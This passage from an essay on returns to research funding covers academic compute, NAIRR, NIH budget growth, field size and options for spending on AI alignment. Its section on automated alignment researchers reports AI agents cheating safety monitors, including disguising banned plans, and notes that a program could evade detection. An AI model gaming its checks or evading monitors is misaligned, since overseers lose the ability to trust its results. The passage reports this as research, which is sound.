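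Relying on companies' models also affects what academics study. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to about 3% of the total, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Google had chosen the subject of these papers, though many of them were probably useful.

Some useful checks do require training a model from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images and text. CLIP's success seemed to come from a particular training method, but controlled experiments two or three years later showed that the method contributed less than it had seemed to. Academics could have learned this sooner if more of them had been able to train such models, and other researchers might have spent less time building on the wrong explanation.

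### What public schemes have supplied

The main American attempt to close the gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in 2024, and the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced its first awards that May. The NSF says the pilot has since supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners. Researchers can use the resources for free. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a university guide from UCR Research Computing, says they can apply to run training jobs on hundreds of GPUs or to receive credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

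The NSF reports that one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 GPUs. Shared equally among 800 projects, that is 1,250 hours each, enough to train the one-billion-parameter Pythia once but not the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Used together, the million hours would cover about 160 training runs of the larger Pythia, or a single run of the model that needs 100 times as much computing. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs provides a million GPU-hours every five hours. Public schemes on this scale can help many groups reach the lower thresholds, but they can't put academics on equal terms with the largest companies.

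The evidence on results is mostly examples. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project, presented at NeurIPS, that tested how well AI models can tie and untie knots. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours of computing for David Baker's group and a project by doctoral students in Utah to test whether compressed language models are reliable. Baker's lab was already famous, so it might have found the computing time elsewhere. The students' project could help more people, because reliable compressed models would let other groups work with fewer GPUs.

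A count of projects doesn't show how much research the scheme added. To estimate that, the NSF would have to compare successful applicants with similar ones whom it turned down, as the studies of NIH grants did. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) is a precedent in computing. It used the allocation process of XSEDE, another NSF-funded computing scheme, to isolate the effect of limited computing power on research output.

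### Whether scarcity leads to better questions

Some researchers doubt that academics need much more compute. In Gelles and colleagues' survey of more than 500 respondents, 90% said talent had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their current project's budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Some 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years. One respondent deliberately chose projects that needed little compute and said there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

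These answers suggest that for most respondents an extra dollar would do more good if spent on people. But researchers who have already given up on large experiments may not feel short of compute, and the heaviest users were the most worried about getting enough. The survey is also from 2022, when only 2% of papers at the conferences Hao and colleagues studied were about foundation models, compared with 35% in 2024.

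On a stronger version of this view, scarcity improves research by pushing academics towards questions that companies neglect. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic AI research covers a wider range of topics, while companies concentrate on what they can sell. Shortages can also encourage efficiency. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers turned to models that need less compute after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. DeepSeek built its best-known models on a chip designed to comply with the restrictions. But DeepSeek is a company with far more hardware than a university group, so its success doesn't show that such a group can manage with four GPUs.

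The early university computers are evidence against the stronger claim that scarcity steers scientists towards better questions. If it did, citations per paper should have fallen when the computers arrived, but both citations per paper and the number of papers rose. Access to computers moved scientists away from empirical work towards simulation and new methods, but this doesn't seem to have made their work less useful to others.

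A funder who wants academics to study neglected questions can also fund that research directly. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public schemes favour research that companies are unlikely to do enough of, such as independent scrutiny of large models, work on neglected tropical diseases, and tools for languages with few resources. Some of those projects would need more than four GPUs.

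## Moving from one lab to a whole field

A funder can't infer the returns to funding a whole field from how a typical lab's output changes with its funding. The more basic reason is that new money can go to new labs. Another is that a lab's output depends partly on how many other labs its field has. For example, twenty AI labs that share a cluster can each run experiments that none of them could afford alone.

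Suppose a field has ten equally good labs on $400,000 a year each, and its budget rises from $4 million to $40 million. If the same ten labs share all the money equally and the elasticity is 0.6, output rises about fourfold. If the increase pays for ninety more labs that are just as good, output rises tenfold, even though returns still diminish within every lab. If the new labs are only half as productive as the old ones, output rises 5.5 times. Adding labs produces more than enlarging the existing ones as long as the new labs average more than a third of the original labs' productivity.

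### Why returns to a field may fall or rise

The ninetieth new lab will probably be worse than the first, because the people best suited to the field may already work in it or may not want to leave their current work.

Labs may also duplicate each other's work. If each lab picked at random from 50 equally promising problems, ten labs would cover about 9 of them and a hundred labs about 43, so ten times as many labs would cover less than five times as many problems. Real labs avoid some of this duplication by talking to each other. Some overlap is worth funding, because a second attempt can succeed where the first fails. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 20% chance of success, a second attempt adds 16 percentage points to the chance that somebody solves it.

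Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, which leaves harder ones for later researchers. Readers also have limited time, so in a crowded field they may stick to papers that are already well known.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. A $2 million software tool that made every lab in a field 10% more productive would be worth $400,000 a year to a field of ten labs with annual budgets of $400,000 each, so it would pay for itself in five years. With a hundred such labs, it would take six months. A larger field also allows specialisation. In a field of fifty labs, one can do nothing but build measuring tools for the others, which probably isn't possible in a field of three. Researchers also need enough colleagues to check their work, train their students and hire their graduates. The benefit of having more colleagues must level off eventually, because nobody can keep up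 with a thousand of them.

The evidence for rising returns is mostly indirect. For example, some studies found increasing returns for whole universities and institutes. Universities differ from fields, but sharing equipment and colleagues could raise returns in both. These benefits should matter most when a field is small, because the first shared tool or the first few colleagues make the biggest difference.

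### The logarithmic model

The best-known simple model of field returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that in an area with many different problems, value grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested:

V = k ln(R) + c

where V is the value of the field's results, R is everything the field has spent so far, and k and c are constants. Each doubling of R then adds the same amount of value.

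Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, all equally valuable. The first $1 million solves ten problems. The next ten cost $10 million, and the ten after that cost $100 million.

To reach this result, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems are one-off and not too similar, and that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

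Cotton-Barratt found that returns diminish in a similar way whether researchers choose perfectly, taking the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost first, or don't know which problems are easiest and work on all of them at once. The decline is somewhat slower in the second case. In one of his spreadsheet examples, with 100 problems that each cost 5% more than the last, doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under an exact logarithmic law. This happened because the field was running out of problems and could concentrate on those that remained. He doubts that this is realistic, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it settles.

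Cotton-Barratt argues that expected returns are still roughly logarithmic if the field instead has one central problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose the cost of solving the problem is equally likely to fall in any of the four tenfold ranges between $1 million and $10 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending within those limits then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a solution.

### A tenfold increase in spending

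Under the logarithmic model, a dollar added to total spending of R buys k/R of value. Raising spending from R to 10R costs 9R and adds k ln(10), or about 2.30k, of value. The average added dollar therefore buys 2.30k/(9R), about 26% of what the first added dollar buys, and the last buys k/(10R), or 10% of what the first buys.

A power law, V = aR^b, gives a more optimistic answer. The table shows what the average added dollar buys, as a percentage of what the first added dollar buys.

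| Returns to the field | Spending doubles | Spending rises tenfold | Spending rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Power law, b = 0.33 | 78% | 38% | 11% |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | 83% | 48% | 18% |
| Power law, b = 0.8 | 93% | 74% | 49% |
| Proportional, b = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of row depends on how the difficulty of problems relates to their value, not on the exponents measured for labs, since a field can grow by adding labs. If problems that are 100 times as hard are typically 10 times as valuable, the argument that led to the logarithm leads to a square root instead (b = 0.5), and the average added dollar in a tenfold increase in funding buys nearly twice as much as under the logarithmic model.

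The 26% applies to growth in R, not growth in a field's annual budget. R is cumulative because a solved problem stays solved. If a field has spent $100 million in its history and normally spends $10 million a year, giving it ten times its usual budget for one year would only double R. The average added dollar would then buy 69% as much as the first.

Some evidence from mature fields supports logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries were arriving at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. American drug approvals followed the same pattern. But stricter trial requirements would also raise the cost of each approval, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the shortage of easy drugs may not fully explain the pattern.

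If the law holds, a funder can estimate k from past growth. In Cotton-Barratt's example, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and produces an extra 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy each year. On those figures, doubling all the research ever done would add about 14 months.

The logarithm is probably too pessimistic for young fields. Cotton-Barratt says the model breaks down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Using the square root would move a young field from 26% to 48% in the table. However, the number of first-rate contributors is a crude measure of progress, and Cotton-Barratt has doubts about it too.

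### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The doubling of the NIH budget shows what can happen when a whole field suddenly gets more money. Between 1998 and 2003, annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for inflation in research costs. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined the effects on scientists. The table shows its figures for R01 grants.

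| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for new projects | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards for new projects | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate, new projects | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate, first submissions for new projects | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average award, new projects | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |
| Success rate, continuing projects | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |

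By 2003, the number of awards for new projects had risen by 30% and their average size by 59%, or about a third after adjusting for inflation in research costs. The doubling enlarged individual grants about as much as it increased their number, so it isn't a clean test of returns to funding a field. Most of the additional grants went to previous recipients. Experienced applicants won about 950 more R01-type awards in 2003 than in 1998, while first-time applicants won fewer than 250 more.

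Then the growth stopped, and by 2007 the NIH's real budget was 11% below its 2004 level. That was still nearly 50% more than in 1998, yet the success rate for new projects was 19%, lower than before the doubling. There were more scientists to support, and they were each submitting more proposals because they were afraid of losing their labs.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the squeeze with a formula that economists use for factories and machines:

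K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_(t−1)

A field of 1,000 researchers in which 5% leave each year needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years by growing by 200 a year, it needs 250 entrants in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year to stay at 2,000. Openings for newcomers therefore fall by about two-thirds as soon as the field reaches its target, even if nobody cuts the budget.

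Much of the harm fell on young researchers. During the doubling, the number of postdocs rose quickly while the number of PIs hardly changed. About three-quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% to get academic research posts in the 2000s. The average age of a first-time R01 winner rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. This rise began long before the doubling, and the extra money did not reverse it.

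They recommend gradual growth, partly because the disruption from hiring people and building labs probably rises faster than the amount of growth. If disruption rises with the square of the number of researchers added each year, adding 500 in one year is five times as disruptive as adding 100 a year for five years. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an earlier essay by the same two economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, acknowledges that a sharp increase is sometimes better, and one obvious case is when late results would be worth much less.

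The doubling's effect on research output is less clear. The number of American biomedical papers kept growing at about its earlier rate, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of the country's scientific articles between 1995 and 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the extra money, or whether the papers got better. The article-share figures also stop in 2005, too early to include much of the work funded in 2003, given the lag the payroll study found. The matched comparison of first-time R01 winners doesn't settle the question either, because it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the boom's end.

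The lesson about entrants should apply at least as strongly to a young field, because it depends on arithmetic rather than the field's maturity. If a field grows tenfold in a few years and then levels off, openings will fall more than they did in biomedicine, and growth may stop without warning if the field relies on one or two funders. The publication figures are much weaker evidence about a young field, because the NIH was adding money to thousands of established labs, and many of the best ideas in biomedicine probably already had funding.

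### Whether large fields slow down

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested the worry about attention using 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They argue that readers with too many papers to read judge new ones by their relation to famous ones, and that many new ideas arriving at once keep any one of them from spreading.

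As fields grew, citations became more concentrated. The top 1% of papers in electrical engineering got 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

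Stable rankings don't prove that a field is stuck. Chu and Evans give the example of molecular biology, where the same 1976 paper on measuring protein has been the most cited every year since 1982, though hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. (Scientists cite it because they use the method.)

Their disruption results are closer to a returns curve. They count a paper as highly disruptive if its disruption index is in the top 5% across all fields. The last column below is their estimated share multiplied by the number of papers.

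| Papers published per year | Share highly disruptive | Implied number per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Even on these figures, larger fields produce more disruptive papers in total. Going from 1,000 papers to 10,000 multiplies the number of disruptive papers by about 4, an elasticity of 0.6. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by only 1.7, an elasticity of 0.2. Returns diminish throughout, but much more sharply in large fields. A young field that publishes a few hundred papers a year is at the end of this range where returns diminish least.

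The disruption index makes these numbers uncertain, for the reasons given earlier, and a crowded field may push a paper's score towards zero whatever its merits. Cause and effect may also run the other way. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether small new fields explore in many directions until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas, which lets them grow. Field size still had an effect after they accounted for time, but they can't rule out other causes.

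These results are also hard to apply because it is unclear where to draw a field's boundaries. Chu and Evans use broad subjects, such as all of artificial intelligence within computer science. A small speciality within one of these might behave like a small field if its members mainly read each other's work, or like a large one if they compete for the whole subject's attention.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

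A field can also grow by attracting scientists from other topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied the NIH's targeted funding calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million each for research on a narrow subject. He compared each call with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied, to estimate how much potential funding it took to get scientists to change direction by a given amount. He concluded that even small changes take a lot of money.

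*Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change direction by 30%, a common size of change in the data. That is more than any of the NIH's usual grants provide. The online appendix puts this as a fourfold increase in expected funding for a shift of one standard deviation. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that shift is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving on to a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, two projects that most outsiders would consider much the same.

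Most of the $4 million would pay for research. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Winners published more than comparable losers, and closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. A funder who wants people to stay in a field should therefore expect to keep funding them.

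Returns also diminish across a field because switching topics is difficult for scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to a scientist's past work influenced decisions to apply far more than money did, and the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The first recruits to a new field are likely to be people whose work is already close to it, and they take less money to attract than later recruits, who have further to move.

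Myers's dollar figures probably don't apply to young fields outside biology. A biomedical lab may own several pieces of equipment worth over $100,000 each, which can become useless if the lab changes topic. A researcher who works mainly with a computer has less equipment to replace, but changing topic can still mean giving up years of specialised knowledge. The general pattern is more likely to apply, since most scientists are specialists.

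Students face obstacles to changing discipline even before they specialise, so recruiting them early may not be as cheap as it seems. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who change discipline are at a disadvantage in PhD admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to have exceptional publication records. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. A very young field has few people who can write such a letter, so its first recruits may be the hardest to bring in. Each established researcher it gains could make later recruitment easier.

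## Deciding how to spend a large sum on AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes security, policy and the recruitment of new researchers. Most figures on money and staff cover the wider field. Funding has recently grown much faster than the workforce, so anyone with a large new sum to spend has to ask who would do the work.

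### The field in late 2026

The latest full count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical workforce had therefore grown by about 26% a year, and at that rate would have reached about 750 by late 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the author admitted missing organisations that readers pointed out. A post on the blog The Counterfactual puts the number of people working on AI risk at "a few thousand", presumably on a looser definition.

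The share of researchers who work inside AI companies is even less certain. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which implies a few hundred people. That could be a third to a half of technical researchers, if Olson and the 2025 count define safety work the same way.

The number of organisations is also unclear. One funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended grants to 114 organisations in 2026, but not all of them do AI research.

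Figures for outside funding are more recent. The table comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main doubt about the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its public database omits some large grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | It has not published a list of these grants |
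| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | The target comes from a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | This is a maximum, and covers other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | The source is a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | The fund has already revised it down once |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Some of the money appears twice |

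The totals are about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition and starts from $220 million for 2025.

More than half of the money expected in 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The head of its AI safety grants reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These commitments often cover several years of work, so they overstate what the field spends in a year. One is a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab.

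Government programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026, giving about £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, or £450,000 each on average, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Companies also contribute in kind. Carrillo (2026) reports in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that NVIDIA will supply $50 million of computing power a year for five years.

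### Comparing four uses of $1 billion a year

Suppose a funder has an extra $1 billion a year for alignment research. Imagine a field of 50 equal groups, each with 20 staff and $10 million a year, of which $2 million goes on compute. A group's output rises with its compute to the power of 0.2, close to the estimate for AI papers given earlier, and with the rest of its budget to the power of 0.4. Together they give the familiar elasticity of 0.6. The funder has four options:

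- Enlarge existing groups, so that each has $30 million a year.
- Found 100 new groups with $10 million each, which turn out half as productive as the old ones.
- Train and recruit people at $200,000 each, the most that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, pays for a career change. Half leave at once and the rest stay five years, half as productive as current staff. The funder also pays the usual $500,000 a year to employ each of them.
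- Buy compute, which raises the field's spending on it from $100 million to $1.1 billion.

The table shows how much each option adds to the field's output. The middle column uses the assumptions above, and the other two change the assumption in brackets.

| Use of the money | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge existing groups | 44% (elasticity 0.33) | 93% (elasticity 0.6) | 141% (elasticity 0.8) |
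| Found new groups | 50% (a quarter as productive) | 100% (half) | 160% (four-fifths) |
| Train and recruit | 43% (a quarter as productive) | 86% (half) | 138% (four-fifths) |
| Buy compute | 18% (elasticity 0.07) | 62% (elasticity 0.2) | 232% (elasticity 0.5) |

Funding new groups ranks first in the middle column, but its lead over enlarging existing groups is too small to rely on. By the break-even calculation, new groups are the better choice if they are at least 47% as productive as existing ones. That threshold is 22% if the elasticity is 0.33 and 70% if it is 0.8. Spending on compute is better than funding new groups only if the elasticity for compute is above 0.29. The citation estimates are lower, but they come mostly from papers that used eight GPUs or fewer.

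The ranking changes if new groups take staff from old ones. The 100 new groups need 2,000 people. If 500 of them leave existing groups that can't replace them, those groups lose half their staff and 24% of their output. The net gain from founding groups is then 76%, less than from enlarging or training. This is a real risk. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He may well do more good at Resolution, but his work at the institute also had value.

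The gain from founding new groups also depends on the time horizon. A group that needs 18 months to become productive loses half of its output over three years but only 15% over ten, and the gain shrinks by the same proportion. Coefficient Giving is planning partly for the possibility that AI will transform society within a few years, which favours groups that can start now.

The best policy is probably to split the money between new and existing groups. Suppose the best 50 new groups are 70% as productive as existing ones and the next 50 are only 30% as productive, so the average is still 50%. Funding the best 50 and spending the other $500 million on existing groups raises output by 122%, more than spending the whole sum on either new or existing groups.

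### What money can't buy quickly

Existing groups are most short of people who can supervise. At $500,000 each, $1 billion pays for 2,000 staff, but the technical workforce is perhaps 750 people. If it keeps growing by 26% a year, adding 2,000 more will take over five years. Some groups are trying to grow faster. Kairos, which trains and recruits people for the field, has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six.

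New recruits alone don't remove this limit. AI safety fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but experienced researchers who can guide them are hard to find. The post on The Counterfactual proposes hiring senior researchers from AI companies, where most earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. Suppose one of them costs $1 million and supervises four juniors, raising each from a quarter to half of an average researcher's productivity. That adds the output of one average researcher. The senior recruit costs as much as two, so their own work has to match the output of the other.

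Training looks much better if other funders have money for salaries but can't find people to hire, because the funder then pays $400,000 for each researcher who stays, instead of $2.9 million for training plus five years of employment. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so the first few training grants may do more good than the table suggests. But if the whole billion went to training, within a year or two there would be more new researchers than other funders could pay.

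New groups need founders, sound research directions and someone to judge their plans. In September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders that offers anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It says its main constraint is its own staff time. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), it says it expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates the extra billion needs 10 to 33 more grantmakers, compared with the 30 to 60 in the whole field by The Counterfactual's count. Even 33 would cost perhaps 1% of the money, but they are hard to hire. Coefficient Giving says in the same post that it routinely hires fewer than it planned.

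At the A100 price quoted earlier, $1 billion rents about 62,000 of the chips for a year, or 62 for each of the imaginary field's 1,000 staff. But some experiments also need access to the inner workings of a company's most advanced model, which renting chips doesn't provide. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's view that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do work that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing, while outsiders are better suited to exploring ideas that don't fit a company's plans. OpenAI has an interest in keeping that division of labour, but a funder who buys compute without arranging access to models will largely have to accept it.

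### How much the field can absorb

Grantmakers who think the field can absorb far more money point to the opportunities they keep finding. Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants above $20 million in this area during 2026. The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, as saying that his team had tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and that he thought the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same. If he is right, returns at this scale are close to constant. But he was judging his own team's grants before most of the work was finished.

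In a comment on the recruiting post, a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers to give it to them. The post's author replied that some groups want a wider range of funders, some are waiting for a review, and some could use more money well, but not as well as other grantees could. The commenter's case is persuasive for the next $50 million, but that is only 5% of the billion, and spending the rest would take another 95 such organisations.

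The post on The Counterfactual says the field can't absorb billions for research. The field would instead spend the money on media campaigns and lobbying, because those industries already exist. That could help pass safety rules, but it wouldn't produce the alignment research the rules might require.

In Chuzeville's scenario, donations from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders bring the field $6.84 billion in 2028, but it can use only $920 million of that responsibly. Its capacity doesn't catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. He stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $920 million in 2026. Either the field can absorb more than Chuzeville assumes, or some of the 2026 money falls outside his strict definition or won't be well spent.

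The timing of the next wave of funding is also uncertain. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. A funder who expects that money should spend more now on developing supervisors and founders, which takes years, and avoid bidding up the pay of the few who already exist.

### Whether papers show progress

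Papers and citations measure output less well in AI alignment than in biomedicine. Much alignment work appears in reports and blog posts, and its importance may have little to do with the number of papers. AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that has bad intentions, accounts for only 9 of about 2,300 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. Yet Coefficient Giving cites Redwood's early work on control as a reason to trust the lab with more than $70 million.

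Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. RESI, an institute whose leaders include cryptographers, argues that tests can find failures but can't show that an important class of failures is absent. It wants precise definitions of safety and mechanisms with provable guarantees. Researchers who agree may see little lasting value in a well-cited paper that improves a test score, while those who think guarantees are out of reach for today's models may doubt that a well-cited theorem has lasting value.

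A returns curve based on citations would therefore partly reflect which view is more popular. If large groups mostly run tests and small ones mostly prove theorems, the curve could bend either way for reasons unrelated to size. A funder can reduce this bias by comparing groups that work on the same kind of problem, and by counting specific uses of their work, such as a company adopting a safeguard or an outside team reproducing a result.

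### Automated researchers

The estimates so far assume that people do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far AI agents could replace them. They chose ten known failures, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each one, the procedure was roughly this:

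1. Four agents survey the existing research.
2. Five others, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program checks the code for forbidden short cuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety tests and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
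6. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

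The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting GPUs, while a person cost $150 an hour.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans in two ways. Each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The human participants also may not have been the strongest in the field. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model the agents used.

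The larger caveat is that every failure already had good tests. Agents that trained against a single test found no methods that worked beyond it, so somebody had to build several tests for each failure. The monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, but some disguised a banned plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating, though a program that tried harder to avoid detection might have escaped the monitors.

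Whether people remain the limit depends on how much of the agents' output they have to check. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960 and produce about 150 methods, or $6.40 per method before GPU costs. If an expert must spend two hours checking each method, that costs $300 per method, nearly 50 times as much as producing it. Even if the agents were free, the total would barely fall. If the tests are good enough that the expert only has to check the winning method, checking costs $300 in total, and agents and GPUs become the main expense.

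In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) explain why the cheaper arrangement may not work for the questions that matter most. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test on a weak, safe model implies about a powerful one. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes people don't notice, even without intending to deceive anyone.

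Combining results is another such task. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If all ten rely on the same flawed measure, the chance is still 10%. Agents with the same training are likely to share flaws, so thousands of their studies could repeat the same mistake and look like overwhelming evidence. In most sciences later work corrects such mistakes, but a company might have released the model by then. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people supervising such a programme to a funding body judging the results of its grants.

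Automation could therefore move compute from the bottom of the earlier table to the top, but only for problems with reliable tests. For other problems, automation makes experienced people more valuable, because someone has to design the tests and interpret the results. A funder could prepare by paying for new tests, keeping some secret from the agents, and hiring independent teams to look for errors in automated work.

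### How a funder could measure its own returns

The funder's own grants can provide the best evidence about its returns, but it has to plan how to collect that evidence before making them. The first step is to vary the size of the grants. To avoid the selection problem, the funder could agree on a low and a high budget with each successful applicant, then choose between them at random.

The gap between the two budgets should be wide. Suppose the standard deviation of output among similar groups equals the mean. If the high budget is twice the low one, the funder needs about 280 groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an elasticity of 0.6 from proportional returns. If it is four times the low one, about 70 are enough. Coefficient Giving made 232 AI safety grants in 2025, so the largest funders could run an experiment with 70 groups, though they might have to leave out groups with higher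 fixed costs.

Funding groups in stages would make such an experiment safer. A group could receive a small grant for a year, then apply for a larger one if it meets conditions set at the start. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar: applicants who win one of its quick "Speculation Grants" are guaranteed consideration in its main round. But giving larger grants only to the most successful groups would reintroduce selection bias. The funder should instead hold a lottery among the groups that qualify, giving some the larger grant immediately and others a year later.

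Rejected applicants are the next source of evidence. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a programme at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed applications received nothing. Following up with those 58 applicants would cost little and show what the grants made possible. The funder would need to record every reviewer's score and ask the rejected applicants what they did next and who else funded them. Many will have found money elsewhere, because AI safety funders share applications. Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round, imports applications from three other programmes, including grantmaking.ai.

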